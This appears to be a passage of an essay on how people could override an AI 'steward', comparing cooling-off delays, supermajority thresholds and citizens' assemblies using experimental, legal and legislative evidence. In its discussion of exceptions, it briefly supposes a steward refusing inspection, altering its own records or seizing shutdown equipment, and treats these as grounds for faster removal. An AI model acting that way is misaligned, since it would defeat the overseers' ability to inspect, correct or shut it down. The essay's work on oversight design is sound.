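The MAX grounding had a list of faults to fix and tests to pass, so everyone knew what would end it. The sheep controls began with a forecast, and when the forecast failed, officials did not have to justify continuing them. A mistaken override does more harm the longer it lasts. A drafter can therefore lower *M* by setting out in advance how a sound steward can return to work, which also reduces the evidence people need before they can safely act.

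## Setting a cooling-off delay

A delay is the easiest filter to write into an override rule, since drafters only have to specify a number of days. They hope that during the wait fear will fade, new information will arrive, and people who think the override is a mistake will have time to organise and make their case.

An individual's fear fades, sometimes quickly. *Anger, Rationality and Neuroeconomics* (Zizzo, 2003) cites a study by the psychologist Nico Frijda and colleagues in which people reported how long a recent emotional episode had lasted. Half of the episodes were over within an hour and 78 per cent within a day. But an emotion can become a longer-lasting mood if nothing leads the person to see the event differently. Members of a frightened public can also keep alarming one another, so the group calms down only if fear fades in its members faster than it spreads between them.

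Groups can gather more information and hear more criticism during a delay than individuals can. A person who waits alone for a week may learn nothing, whereas a country can send inspectors and hold debates. But the country has to arrange these, because the delay only provides the time.

### Ten minutes, an hour and a day

Most of the laboratory evidence comes from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Many people reject very low offers even though it costs them money, partly out of anger, so the game is a rough model of an angry override.

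Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, had 168 students play an ultimatum game over 10 euros. Some responders answered at once, and others first filled in a questionnaire that took about ten minutes. Nobody who answered at once accepted an offer of 1 euro, and 16 per cent accepted 2 euros. After the questionnaire, 66 per cent accepted 1 euro and 75 per cent accepted 2. That is a very large effect for a ten-minute delay, but each group had only 42 responders, and only some of them received low offers.

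Other experiments have found much weaker effects, or none. In *Emotions, rejections, and cooling off in the ultimatum game* (2001), Bosman and colleagues made responders wait an hour and found no effect. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, ran a much larger online test with 1,250 people. Responders made a decision and then learned that they could revise it 24 hours later. When the researchers paid in cash, rejections of an 8-to-2 split fell only from 43 to 39 per cent. When they paid in lottery tickets for prizes of 500 euros, to imitate high stakes, rejections fell from 28 to 21 per cent.

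Oechssler and colleagues conclude that cooling off works when the stakes are high, which would be encouraging for override rules, but their evidence is weak. In the lottery version, 11 people switched from rejecting to accepting and 3 switched the other way, a difference that is statistically significant only on a one-sided test. Across both versions, 51 of the 71 people who had rejected the unequal split still rejected it a day later.

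Waiting doesn't always make people more lenient. *Fast to Forgive, Slow to Retaliate* (Ferguson, Maltby and colleagues, 2014) imposed delays of up to 15 seconds and found that longer ones made people more likely to reject a mildly unfair 60:40 split. *The effects of time delay in reciprocity games* (Neo, Yu and colleagues, 2013) found that a delay reduced rejections in the ultimatum game but had no effect in an investment game, where players can repay generosity. *Trustors' disregard for trustees deciding intuitively or reflectively* (Cabrales, Espín and colleagues, 2021) found that a forced ten-second wait did not change whether people repaid trust in two yes-or-no games.

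It is also unclear whether the calmer decision is better. By Grimm and Mengel's figures, a proposer earns most by offering 5 euros when responders answer at once, but by offering 1 euro when they have to wait. A public that reliably calms down can be easy to mistreat. Grimm and Mengel mention officials' habit of announcing bad news on Friday afternoons, and a steward's operator could use a mandatory delay in much the same way.

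Responders in these experiments had nothing to find out while they waited. The experiments test whether feelings fade, but not whether a delay improves people's judgment of a disputed fact, such as whether a steward is failing.

### Guns and sales contracts

American gun laws provide evidence about longer waits and graver decisions. Many states have at some time made handgun buyers wait before collecting their weapon, typically for two to seven days. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, compared changes in gun deaths between 1970 and 2014 in states that adopted a wait with changes elsewhere. Waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17 per cent. They found the same reduction in a natural experiment, the federal Brady Act, which imposed a five-day wait on 19 states between 1994 and 1998. Homicides by other means did not change significantly,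 so people did not seem to switch to other weapons.

The result for suicides was less secure, because it did not hold up when the analysis allowed each state its own long-term trend. Later work has found a reduction, but its size is uncertain. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* summarises a 2025 paper by Arnold and Priestley that found about 5 per cent fewer gun suicides. *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026) found a 12 per cent fall, with no sign that people switched to other methods. A more cautious analysis from the research organisation RAND, *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, covered six kinds of gun law, including waiting periods, and found that the effects of individual laws were generally small and very uncertain.

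Making gun buyers wait a few days probably prevents some deaths. But a gun buyer decides alone, and one who still wants the gun after five days can have it and usually loses little by waiting. A country that waits to remove a failing steward may lose the chance to do so. Luca and colleagues also point out that a wait may work without calming anyone, because the period in which the person could have used the weapon ends before they get it. A delay that worked this way would block warranted overrides along with panicked ones.

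A waiting period also has to be hard to avoid. Arnold and Priestley found that waiting periods had the largest effects in counties at least 50 miles from a state without one. A 14-day delay on parliamentary votes won't prevent a hasty shutdown if a minister can cut off the steward's electricity by decree.

Consumer law uses a different kind of delay, in which the sale goes ahead unless the buyer cancels within a set period, typically three days, and hardly any buyers do. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) reports a survey of American businesses that had to offer this right. Of those that gave only written notice, 53 per cent said that buyers never cancelled, compared with 27 per cent of those that also told buyers in person. In a 1981 survey of more than 1,400 consumers, none reported using the right, although 43 per cent of those asked about it could describe it without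 prompting.

The right to cancel may be useful even if few buyers use it. Sovern told Marketplace (2024) that sellers may have responded to the right by making better offers, which buyers have less reason to cancel, or that it may do no good. *Cooling off periods in franchise contracts* (2017) argues that such rules have lasted for reasons other than their effectiveness. With an override, the worry is that people may lose their enthusiasm during the wait but do nothing about it, so a decision few of them still want takes effect.

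### When a known delay starts a rush

Stock exchanges also use delays against panic, through circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall by a set amount. China introduced one in January 2016 that stopped trading for 15 minutes when an index of large companies fell 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day at 7 per cent. On 4 January, the scheme's first day, the index hit the first limit, then hit the second within minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January the market closed for the day less than half an hour after it opened. The regulator suspended the scheme that evening, after four trading days.

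The usual explanation is the magnet effect, in which the price moves towards a limit because investors hurry to sell before a halt traps them. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by the economist Hui Chen and co-authors, models this. Optimistic investors who have borrowed to buy shares need to reduce their holdings before a halt because they cannot do so during one. As a halt becomes more likely, the price falls towards what pessimists would pay and becomes more volatile, which further raises the chance of a halt. The paper also reports supporting evidence from market data. It does not conclude that breakers are always harmful, because a halt can help when much of the trading is irrational speculation.

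American experience supports that caution. Circuit breakers halted the US market on four days in March 2020, but the market didn't fall far enough to trigger a second halt on any of those days. The first two American limits are falls of 7 and 13 per cent, much further apart than China's, so investors had less reason to fear another halt as soon as trading resumed.

Money-market funds had a similar problem. Investors use these funds almost like bank accounts and expect to withdraw at any time. In 2014, to stop runs, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) allowed some of them to block withdrawals for up to ten business days if their easily sold assets fell below 30 per cent of the total. This block was called a redemption gate. When the pandemic frightened investors in March 2020, the funds open to large institutions lost about 30 per cent of their assets in two weeks, though no fund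 had closed its gate. Withdrawals were heavier from funds closer to the limit. Investors might have left the weakest funds first anyway, but the SEC concluded that the threat of gates had encouraged the run, and it removed the gates in 2023.

In both cases people rushed because those who left first did better than those who left last. A vote to remove a steward is different because the result is the same for everyone, so voting early gains nothing. Drafters could still create a rush by making the delay depend on a trigger. Suppose an override normally takes effect at once, but a 30-day wait applies when polls show that more than half the public is alarmed. If polls showed 45 per cent alarmed, anyone who wanted the steward removed would have good reason to force a vote that week, before the wait applied. Applying the same wait to every override removes this incentive.

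A cooling-off delay still leaves people who depend on the steward with a reason to protect themselves before the decision. If the night watchman might be gone in 30 days, each government it restrains would have a reason to start rearming on the first day, in case its rivals did. Hospitals might switch to worse systems that they could be sure of keeping. By the final vote, these preparations could make the steward look as if it were failing. A shorter delay would limit this, as would keeping the steward's protective duties in force until a replacement was ready, at least where those duties are not the ones in doubt.

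### The clock, the exceptions and the second vote

The American Truth in Lending Act gives borrowers three days to cancel certain loans secured on their homes. The three days start when the borrower signs or when the lender delivers the required information, whichever is later, so a lender who withholds information only prolongs the borrower's right to cancel. The same clause in an override rule would have the opposite effect, because the wait delays the people who want the steward removed. An operator could postpone the override indefinitely by withholding the records. The waiting period should therefore start when someone formally proposes the override. The operator should have to deliver the records early in that period, and the period should keep running if the operator misses the deadline.

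The starting event should also be public and hard to falsify. Sovern quotes a 1962 British report which warned that a dishonest salesman might lie about the order of events. He also notes that 82 per cent of buyers in the 1981 survey received their goods after the three days were over, so they had to decide whether to cancel before seeing what they had bought. A 14-day delay would cause the same problem if the inspectors' report was due on the twentieth day.

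The federal waiting period under the Brady Act was meant to give police time for a background check, and it ended in 1998 when an instant check became available. An override delay could likewise end as soon as two separate teams have confirmed the alleged fault, with a fixed maximum in case they never agree.

Some evidence should shorten the wait further. A model consumer law from 1970 let buyers give up their cooling-off period if they needed something urgently in an emergency. An exception that broad would not work for overrides, since a panicking public will sincerely believe it faces an emergency. The rule could instead list facts that officials can check within hours, such as the steward refusing an inspection, altering its own records or taking control of equipment needed to switch it off. New evidence should not lengthen the wait, because opponents of an override can nearly always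 find something else to investigate.

Drafters also have to decide whether people must vote again when the wait ends. Without a second vote, the override takes effect unless somebody organises a repeal, and the consumer evidence suggests that people seldom undo a decision on their own initiative. Harrison reports in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* that around 30 per cent of consumers responded only when the seller contacted them to ask whether they still wanted to opt in. Scheduling a second vote would prompt every voter to consider whether they still want the override.

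Supporters of a warranted override may be tired or absent by the second vote. Oechssler and colleagues dealt with a small version of this problem by assuming that anyone who did not answer the second time had not changed their mind. Legislatures could likewise let each member's first vote stand unless the member changes it, so that only an actual change of mind could defeat the override. They could instead put the whole delay before a single vote, which may suit people who find it embarrassing to reverse themselves in public. But this would leave no record of what members thought before the wait, so nobody could tell afterwards whether the delay had made any difference. Some constitutions require an election between two votes, which extends the wait from days to months or years.

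### How much a delay can separate

A delay removes fear that fades by itself but not fear that events or campaigners sustain, so even a long delay has a limited ability to separate panic from a considered change of mind. Suppose that 40 per cent of panics are sustained in this way, and that the number of other panics halves every two days. Suppose also that a failing steward has a 1 per cent chance each day of becoming impossible to correct, as in the earlier calculation of the risk of delay, and that a warranted override counts as passing only if it comes while the steward can still be corrected. The last column uses 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent, for a steward that is failing fast.

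| Length of delay | Warranted overrides that come in time | Panicked overrides that survive | Separating power | Separating power if the steward is failing fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 days | 98% | 70% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 7 days | 93% | 45% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 14 days | 87% | 40% | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 30 days | 74% | 40% | 1.8 | 0.1 |

Almost all of the benefit of a delay comes in the first week. After that, hardly any more panics fade, while more warranted overrides come too late. Even if waiting carried no risk, the separating power could not exceed 2.5, which is 1 divided by the share of panics that do not fade. In the experiment by Oechssler and colleagues, 72 per cent of rejections still stood after a day. If panicked overrides were that persistent, a one-day delay would have a separating power of at most 1.4.

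The delay that best separates panic from a considered change of mind is longer than the delay that does the least harm. In this example, a delay of about 11 days separates them best, but about five days does the least harm if one alarm in six is right and a missed override does 20 times as much harm as a mistaken one. These inputs are invented, and a drafter who considered mistaken overrides the worse error would accept a longer delay.

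If the steward is failing fast, a 14-day delay has a separating power below 1, meaning it lets panicked overrides through more readily than warranted ones, and having no delay would be better. The rule's drafters cannot know in advance how fast a failure will develop, so they have reason to keep the standard wait to about a week and to give officials some way to restrain the steward during it.

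## Setting a vote threshold

A vote threshold requires a majority to win over some of its opponents, whereas a delay leaves the decision with the same majority. The usual threshold is two-thirds. Whether agreement among that many people is a sign of careful judgment depends on how they came to agree, although two-thirds is chosen on the theory that anything with so much support must have good reasons behind it.

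### What a supermajority protects

Most of the case for supermajorities has little to do with panic. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) gives them two tasks: protecting the existing arrangement from accidental majorities, and preventing cycles. In a cycle, a group votes its way back to where it began although nobody has changed their mind. Suppose a parliament has three equal groups, which rank the options as follows:

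- The first prefers keeping the steward, then replacing it, then dissolving it.
- The second prefers replacing it, then dissolving it, then keeping it.
- The third prefers dissolving it, then keeping it, then replacing it.

Two of the three groups would rather dissolve the steward than keep it, two would rather have a replacement than no steward, and two would rather have the original than the replacement.

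The economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff calculated in *On 64%-Majority Rule* (1988) how large a majority would prevent this. They treated each voter's ideal policy as a point in space, with one dimension for each issue, and assumed that voters prefer policies closer to their own point. If opinion forms a single smooth hump, no rival to the average voter's favourite policy can win more than 1 − (*n*/(*n* + 1))^*n* of the vote, where *n* is the number of issues. That limit is 50 per cent for one issue, 56 per cent for two and always below 64 per cent, so under a 64 per cent rule no rival can defeat that policy and cycles cannot occur.

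The result protects policies near the middle of opinion, and the steward may not be among them. It also doesn't hold when opinion is clustered in separate groups, as in the three-group parliament, where every step of the cycle has two-thirds support. The result concerns conflicting preferences, so it doesn't show that 64 per cent of voters are more likely than 51 per cent to be right about a fault.

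In *Originalism and the Good Constitution* (2013), the law professors John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport make the bolder claim that supermajorities produce better constitutional provisions. They argue that because such provisions are hard to repeal, the people adopting them can't be sure how the provisions will affect them later, and so have a reason to make them fair. They also argue that the need for broad support improves debate. A reviewer in Law & Liberty agrees that supermajorities are better than simple majorities for making constitutions, but thinks McGinnis and Rappaport are too optimistic about both effects.

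Their argument supports a high threshold for founding a steward more than for removing one. If a broad majority approved the steward's charter after long debate, it is reasonable to protect the charter from a narrow majority. That reason does not apply to a steward that took office on 51 per cent of the vote. Drafters should also account for existing voting requirements. In Law & Liberty's *Our Supermajoritarian Constitution*, Rappaport treats even the ordinary American process for passing laws as a supermajority rule. An override that had to go through that process would need more than a bare majority even without an added threshold.

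A supermajority rule normally favours whatever is already in place. If 55 per cent of voters want the steward removed and the rule requires two-thirds, it stays with the support of 45 per cent. Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, quote the complaint that the status quo could not get the required majority either. They also describe a symmetrical version, in which keeping the steward would need two-thirds too. They prove that no voting rule can give minorities a veto, treat both options alike and always choose the option with more votes. The symmetrical rule does not meet the last condition, so a 55 to 45 vote produces no decision.

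Repeating a vote until one side reaches two-thirds favors some voters over others. *Repeated Voting with Complete Information* (Kwiek, 2012) models a committee that keeps voting until one side reaches the required majority, while delay leaves its members worse off. In this model, the median voter determines the result under simple majority rule, but voters with more extreme views determine it under a supermajority rule.

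### A hundred voters

Suppose a steward is failing, and each of 100 legislators has a 60 per cent chance of voting to override it, independently of the others. The override passes about 97 per cent of the time if it needs 51 votes, but about 9 per cent of the time if it needs 67, because on average only 60 legislators vote for it.

Now suppose the steward is sound. Any threshold works well if each legislator independently has a 40 per cent chance of wrongly voting to remove it, but neither rule stops the override if 85 legislators vote for removal because of the same alarming report.

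| Votes required | Warranted override passes | Mistaken override passes, independent errors | Mistaken override passes, shared scare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 97% | 1.7% | 100% |
| 60 | 54% | 0.004% | 100% |
| 67 | 9% | 0.000004% | 100% |

Raising the requirement from 51 to 67 votes increases the separating power against independent errors from 58 to about 2 million, although the 51-vote rule already stopped 98 per cent of those errors. Against a shared scare, the same change reduces the separating power from 0.97 to 0.09, so the stricter rule is about eleven times as likely to pass a panicked override as a warranted one. Nobody can tell from the tally which situation the legislators are in, because 85 legislators who judged independently produce the same count as 85 who believed one rumour.

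Thresholds do badly in this example because the failure is difficult to see. A failure as obvious as a blackout might also move 85 legislators together, in which case the 67-vote rule would pass both kinds of override and have a separating power of 1. Better evidence would also help a great deal. If hearings raised each legislator's chance of recognising the failure from 60 to 70 per cent, the 67-vote rule would pass the override 78 per cent of the time.

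### How many votes the evidence requires

If voters are independent and equally accurate, the right threshold can be calculated. Each vote for an override multiplies the odds that the steward is failing by *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the chance that a voter judges correctly, and each vote against divides them by the same amount, so only the margin matters. If voters are right 60 per cent of the time, a 60 to 40 vote multiplies the odds by 1.5^20, or about 3,300.

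The table shows how many votes out of 100 would justify an override if 2 per cent of stewards are failing before anyone votes.

| Chance that each voter is right | Missed override 20 times worse | Both errors equally bad | Mistaken override 20 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53 | 60 | 68 |
| 60% | 52 | 55 | 59 |
| 70% | 51 | 53 | 55 |

A two-thirds threshold is about right only in the top right corner, where voters are barely better than chance and a mistaken override is much worse than a missed one. Even there, 100 such voters would cast 68 votes against a failing steward less than 1 per cent of the time, so the rule would amount to having no override. With more accurate voters, a two-thirds rule blocks overrides even when the vote is already very strong evidence that the steward is failing.

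All of this depends on the voters being independent, and even a small doubt about that can change what a vote means. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* studies a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court that tried capital cases, under which a unanimous vote to convict acquitted the accused. Dewan's explanation is that a ruler who controlled the judges would get a unanimous conviction whether or not the accused was guilty, whereas at least one free judge would usually dissent.

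If 23 judges are each right 60 per cent of the time and are certain to be free of outside control, a unanimous conviction multiplies the odds of guilt by about 11,000. If there is a 1 per cent chance that someone controls them all, the same verdict barely changes the odds, because control is a far likelier explanation for 23 matching votes than 23 separate judgments are. A 22 to 1 vote to convict still multiplies the odds by about 5,000, because a controlled bench would not have produced a dissenter.

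An override rule shouldn't copy this directly. Dewan's result depends on a form of control that produces unanimity regardless of the facts. A public scare usually leaves some people unmoved, so one dissenter doesn't prove that everyone else judged independently. The Sanhedrin's order of voting is easier to borrow, because the most junior judges simply voted first so they couldn't defer to their seniors. Legislators could similarly record their view of the evidence in private before party leaders announce theirs.

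### What Congress passed in a hurry and what it debated

The votes after the attacks of 11 September 2001 show how little a threshold restrains legislators when they are reacting to the same event. On 14 September, Congress authorised the president to use force against those he determined had planned, carried out or helped with the attacks. The authorisation had no end date. Representative Barbara Lee of California cast the only vote against it in either chamber. Six weeks later, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers. The House voted on the final bill the day after it was introduced.

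For comparison, Congress made two other decisions more slowly. It authorised war against Iraq in January 1991, five months after Iraq invaded Kuwait and after three days of debate. It also spent much of 2005 and early 2006 arguing over whether to renew the expiring parts of the PATRIOT Act.

| Decision | House | Senate | Two-thirds in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation of force, 14 September 2001 | 420–1 | 98–0 | Yes |
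| PATRIOT Act, 24–25 October 2001 | 357–66 | 98–1 | Yes |
| Gulf War authorisation, 12 January 1991 | 250–183 | 52–47 | No, in neither |
| PATRIOT Act renewal, December 2005 and March 2006 | 251–174 | 89–10 | No, only in the Senate |

A two-thirds rule in both chambers would have passed the two hurried decisions and blocked the two debated ones. The hurried ones may not have been panicked, since the attacks were real and Congress later renewed much of the PATRIOT Act. The case against the authorisation is stronger, because presidents used it against groups that did not exist in 2001, but people still disagree about whether that was a mistake.

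The Gulf of Tonkin resolution of August 1964 is a clearer example of a shared error. After reports of two attacks on American ships, Congress authorised force in Southeast Asia by 416 to 0 in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate. The second attack almost certainly never happened, and Congress repealed the resolution in January 1971. More than 500 legislators relied on the same wrong information, so only a requirement of unanimity in both chambers would have blocked the resolution.

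A threshold can do some good by forcing a majority to bargain. In December 2005 the PATRIOT Act renewal had a majority in the Senate but not the 60 votes needed to end debate. Its supporters agreed to some further protections for civil liberties, and the Senate passed it in March 2006. Critics thought the concessions were small, but the minority would not have got them under simple majority rule.

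Thresholds have also delayed reforms that hardly anyone would now reverse. Americans had debated women's suffrage for seventy years when a majority of the Senate voted for a constitutional amendment in October 1918. The amendment fell short of the required two-thirds then, fell one vote short in February 1919, and passed that June. The delay was unjust to the women who could not vote in the meantime, but the Senate could still pass the amendment. If a failing steward had a 1 per cent chance each day of becoming uncorrectable, there would be only an 8 per cent chance of still being able to correct it after the same eight months.

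In other cases, people disagree about whether the majority had considered the matter. In 2021, 57 senators voted to convict Donald Trump in his second impeachment trial, ten short of the two-thirds required. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald column *What if the framers got something critical wrong?* (2023) calls this the thwarting of a considered decision. A defender of the threshold could answer that the process was rushed, since the House had impeached him a week after the riot at the Capitol.

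### Why unanimity can make errors more common

Requiring unanimity could backfire, even if two-thirds is not enough to stop a scare. Unanimity is close to the consensus of major powers that the night-watchman essay proposes. The game theorists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed the problem with it for juries in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), and their reasoning also applies to an override.

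Suppose all twelve members of a council must agree to remove the steward, and one member's own evidence suggests that it is sound. Her vote matters only if the other eleven have all voted for removal, since otherwise the override fails. But if they have, and they followed their own evidence, she is probably mistaken. She therefore has a reason to vote for removal against her own evidence. The other members can reason the same way, so the council may remove a steward that many of them privately think is sound.

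The table gives this calculation for members whose evidence is right 60 per cent of the time, assuming the steward is equally likely to be failing or sound and the two errors are equally bad.

| Rule | Warranted override passes | Mistaken override passes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 12 | 67% | 16% |
| 12 of 12, members follow their own evidence | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| 12 of 12, members reason strategically | 43% | 28% |

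When members vote strategically, unanimity is worse than a simple majority on both counts. Under unanimity, a member whose evidence favours the steward votes to remove it 83 per cent of the time, and the separating power is 1.6, compared with 4.2 under a simple majority.

Real groups may do better than this. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested the model in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), with groups of three or six. Under unanimity, many people voted against their own evidence, as the model predicts, but the groups made the error equivalent to convicting an innocent person less often than under majority rule. Members who talk honestly before voting can also pool their evidence, so they have less need to guess what the others know. The model is a good reason not to assume that unanimity is the cautious choice, but it doesn't show that unanimity always increases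 mistaken overrides.

### Choosing the electorate

How strict a percentage threshold is depends on who votes. Dixon and Holden (2009), in *Amending the Constitution*, argue that the two-thirds requirement for amending the American constitution has become harder to meet as Congress has grown. If each voter independently has a 60 per cent chance of supporting an override, a body of 10 reaches two-thirds 38 per cent of the time, a body of 100 reaches it 9 per cent of the time, and a body of 1,000 almost never does. A drafter who copies a threshold from a small council into a national referendum may unintentionally make the rule far stricter.

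Party discipline also matters, because 100 legislators in two disciplined parties may be making only two judgments. *Parliamentary Efficiency under Majority and Supermajority Rules* (2026) simulated a polarised parliament and found that independent members could break deadlocks under simple majority rule. Under a two-thirds rule, the majority party could be left unable to act without the minority's consent.

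Drafters could get more independence by requiring approval from several bodies, such as a legislature, a technical inspectorate and a court, each deciding by simple majority. Suppose each body would approve a warranted override 97 per cent of the time and a panicked one half the time. If scares affect the bodies independently, all three would approve 91 per cent of warranted overrides and 12.5 per cent of panicked ones, making a warranted override about 7 times as likely to pass. If one news report alarms all three together, that ratio falls below 2. The bodies therefore need their own investigators and sources of information as well as separate votes.

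An override of a global steward also needs a way of weighting countries. If each country has one vote, the 65 least populous members of the United Nations, with around 1 per cent of the world's people, could block a two-thirds majority. If votes are in proportion to population, India and China together could block one. The draft European constitution that Goodin and List discuss combined the two measures, requiring a majority or two-thirds of member states that also represented at least three-fifths of the population. This stops many small countries or a few large ones from passing a decision on their own, but it lets either group block one.

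The weights should be harder to change than the steward, because a coalition with enough votes to change the weights can keep giving itself more weight. In *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, Gafni (2025) studies voters who can use a voting rule to replace the rule itself, and who favour whichever rule is likelier to give them their way. In one version of the model, where voters are equally likely to be for or against each future proposal, only dictatorship is sure to survive. Gafni finds somewhat better prospects when voters consider where a change might lead.

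Turnout rules can reverse a result even when nobody's opinion changes. *Absolute Voting Rules* (Vermeule, 2005) distinguishes thresholds that count all members from those that count only the votes cast. In a legislature of 100 with 80 present, two-thirds of the votes cast is 54, while two-thirds of all members is 67, so under the second rule each absence helps the steward. A minimum turnout in a referendum can be worse. Suppose 45 per cent of the electorate would vote for an override and 15 per cent against, and the rule requires half the electorate to take part. If the opponents vote, they lose by three to one, but if they stay at home, the override fails. Requiring the votes in favour to reach a fixed share of the electorate, such as 40 per cent, removes that reason to stay at home.

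### Whether the threshold would last

A threshold can work only while people keep to it. In *Choosing How to Choose* (2004), Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson call a voting rule self-stable if voters using it would not replace it with another. According to Gafni, they found that when the same rule governs both ordinary decisions and changes to itself, simple majority is the only self-stable rule that treats all voters alike. A two-thirds override rule therefore probably needs a separate, stricter rule for amending it.

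Gafni doubts that this separation holds up in practice, because control of budgets, appointments and emergency powers can make a higher threshold ineffective. A bare majority that couldn't dissolve the steward could still stop paying for its computers. Vermeule's *The Force of Majority Rule* recovers an older argument that a strong enough majority will prevail whether or not it should, and that institutions must adapt or fail. If 60 per cent of a country has wanted the steward gone for years, a two-thirds rule may lead to an unlawful shutdown, with none of the checks that a lawful one would include.

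### Pausing, dissolving and the people who depend on the steward

A lower threshold makes sense for pausing the steward than for dissolving it, because a mistaken pause does less harm. In the earlier example of 100 independent voters who are right 60 per cent of the time, 52 votes would justify a pause if a missed failure were 20 times worse than a mistaken pause. Dissolution would need 59 votes if a mistaken dissolution were 20 times worse than a missed failure. Drafters could also raise the threshold as a pause goes on.

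A very high threshold for dissolution can lead people to act too early. Messner and Polborn (2008), in *The option to wait in collective decisions*, model voters who can make an irreversible choice now or wait until they know more. Requiring a supermajority can make them less cautious in the first vote, and may even lead them to approve a choice they would have postponed under simple majority rule. Someone inclined to dissolve the steward has less reason to wait for an inspection if today's two-thirds majority might be gone next month. Making it easy to pause the steward could reduce that pressure, because worried voters would have an alternative to dissolving it.

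The best remaining argument for high thresholds is that they can protect minorities, even from a calm and well-informed majority. Such a majority could vote to remove a steward because the steward prevents it from mistreating a minority, or because it no longer wants to pay for services that only a minority uses. A small country that the night watchman protects from invasion has good reason to want more than a bare majority of its neighbours to agree before the protection ends. On this view, a two-thirds rule is worth having even if its separating power is no better than 1.

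A two-thirds rule can protect a minority, but only if it makes up more than a third of the vote or can find enough allies. Patients who depend on a steward-run health service might be 5 per cent of the electorate, and they would lose under a two-thirds rule if everyone else wanted the steward gone. They would be safer if the rule kept their treatment going until a replacement was ready, or required their separate consent to end it. The threshold also makes things harder for any minority that the steward is harming, which would have to persuade two-thirds of the electorate instead of half to remove it.

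## Convening a deliberative assembly

An assembly chosen by lot gives a small group of ordinary citizens the time and evidence that the rest of the public lacks. This is meant to improve their opinions before they decide, whereas a vote threshold applies to the opinions people already hold. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* counts more than 1,000 such processes worldwide.

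### From the lottery to the vote

Most assemblies follow roughly the same steps:

1. Organisers invite a large number of people at random. From those who accept, they draw members by lot so that the group matches the population in age, sex, region and similar respects.
2. Members receive a written briefing with the basic facts and the main arguments for each option.
3. Experts and advocates give evidence, and members question them.
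4. Members discuss what they have heard in groups of about ten. A moderator makes sure that everyone speaks but does not offer opinions.
5. Members vote, usually by secret ballot.

A deliberative poll is a shorter kind of assembly that typically lasts a weekend and involves several hundred people. James Fishkin of Stanford University began developing it in the late 1980s and first ran one in Britain in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026). Participants answer the same confidential questionnaire at the start and the end, so the organisers can measure how far opinion has moved. They don't have to agree on recommendations.

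Several of these features work against panic. Choosing members by lottery prevents campaigners from packing the assembly with their supporters. Private answers and secret ballots protect members who would otherwise say whatever their neighbours approve of, and members who have questioned a witness have less need to copy other people's beliefs. But no step is designed to calm members down, and some may leave as frightened as they arrived, although with better reasons for their fear.

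### Two assemblies and an experiment in Colorado

The best-known deliberative poll is America in One Room. In September 2019, 523 registered voters from 47 states spent a weekend discussing immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of 844 people did not attend. According to Participedia, an online database of public participation, the organisers used stratified sampling to select both groups.

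Republicans and Democrats began far apart on 26 of the 49 proposals. By the end of the weekend they had moved closer on 22 of those, and the movement was statistically significant on 19. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) presents this as evidence that discussion can narrow partisan divisions. This convergence doesn't show that people's judgment improved, since two parties can come to agree on something mistaken.

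According to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), participants also eventually went back to their old views, although they remained more likely to take part in civic life. This is a problem for using an assembly to identify a considered change of mind, which ought to last. Participants may have forgotten good arguments, or may have been going along with the mood of the weekend.

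Stanford CDDRL's *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues* reports that overall dissatisfaction fell by 18 percentage points, to 54 per cent, in a later America in One Room poll on democratic reform. If an assembly on an AI steward reduced dissatisfaction in the same way, it might have calmed a panic, or it might have made people complacent about a failing steward.

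Ireland used an assembly to prepare a constitutional change. A 1983 referendum had approved the Eighth Amendment, which committed the state to defending the right to life of the unborn, with due regard to the equal right to life of the mother. Parliament later asked a Citizens' Assembly to consider the amendment (Carolan, 2017, *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly*). According to Participedia, the assembly had 99 members. They met on five weekends between October 2016 and April 2017 and questioned legal and medical experts.

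The Journal, an Irish news site, reported that 87 per cent of the votes were against keeping the article in full. *Citizens Assembly Overwhelming Endorses Dramatic Increase in Abortion Access* (The University Times, 2017) reported that 64 per cent favoured access to abortion on request in a later ballot. A parliamentary committee then recommended a referendum, and on 25 May 2018 voters removed the amendment by 66.4 to 33.6 per cent, according to the Council of Europe.

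The 64 and 66.4 per cent figures are not directly comparable because they come from different questions. The share opposed to keeping the article as it stood was about 20 points higher in the assembly than in the electorate, though a majority of each opposed it, a year apart. These results don't show whether the assembly persuaded voters or only anticipated their decision. A two-thirds threshold would have blocked the repeal by a fraction of a percentage point, after 19 months of hearings, reports and campaigning.

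Ireland is evidence that an assembly can let a slow, well-argued reversal through, but not that it can stop a panic, because there was no panic to stop.

Discussion can also make people more extreme. In 2005 Cass Sunstein, Reid Hastie and David Schkade brought together about sixty people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. In small groups with others from their own city, they discussed a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards the Boulder groups were more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, even in anonymous answers, and members of each group agreed with one another more than before. In a like-minded group, people hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour, and agreement makes them more confident.

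Fishkin's groups were mixed and had moderators, balanced briefings and a whole weekend to deliberate. The Colorado groups had none of these, so comparing the two doesn't show which feature matters most, or which one a drafter could safely drop to save money.
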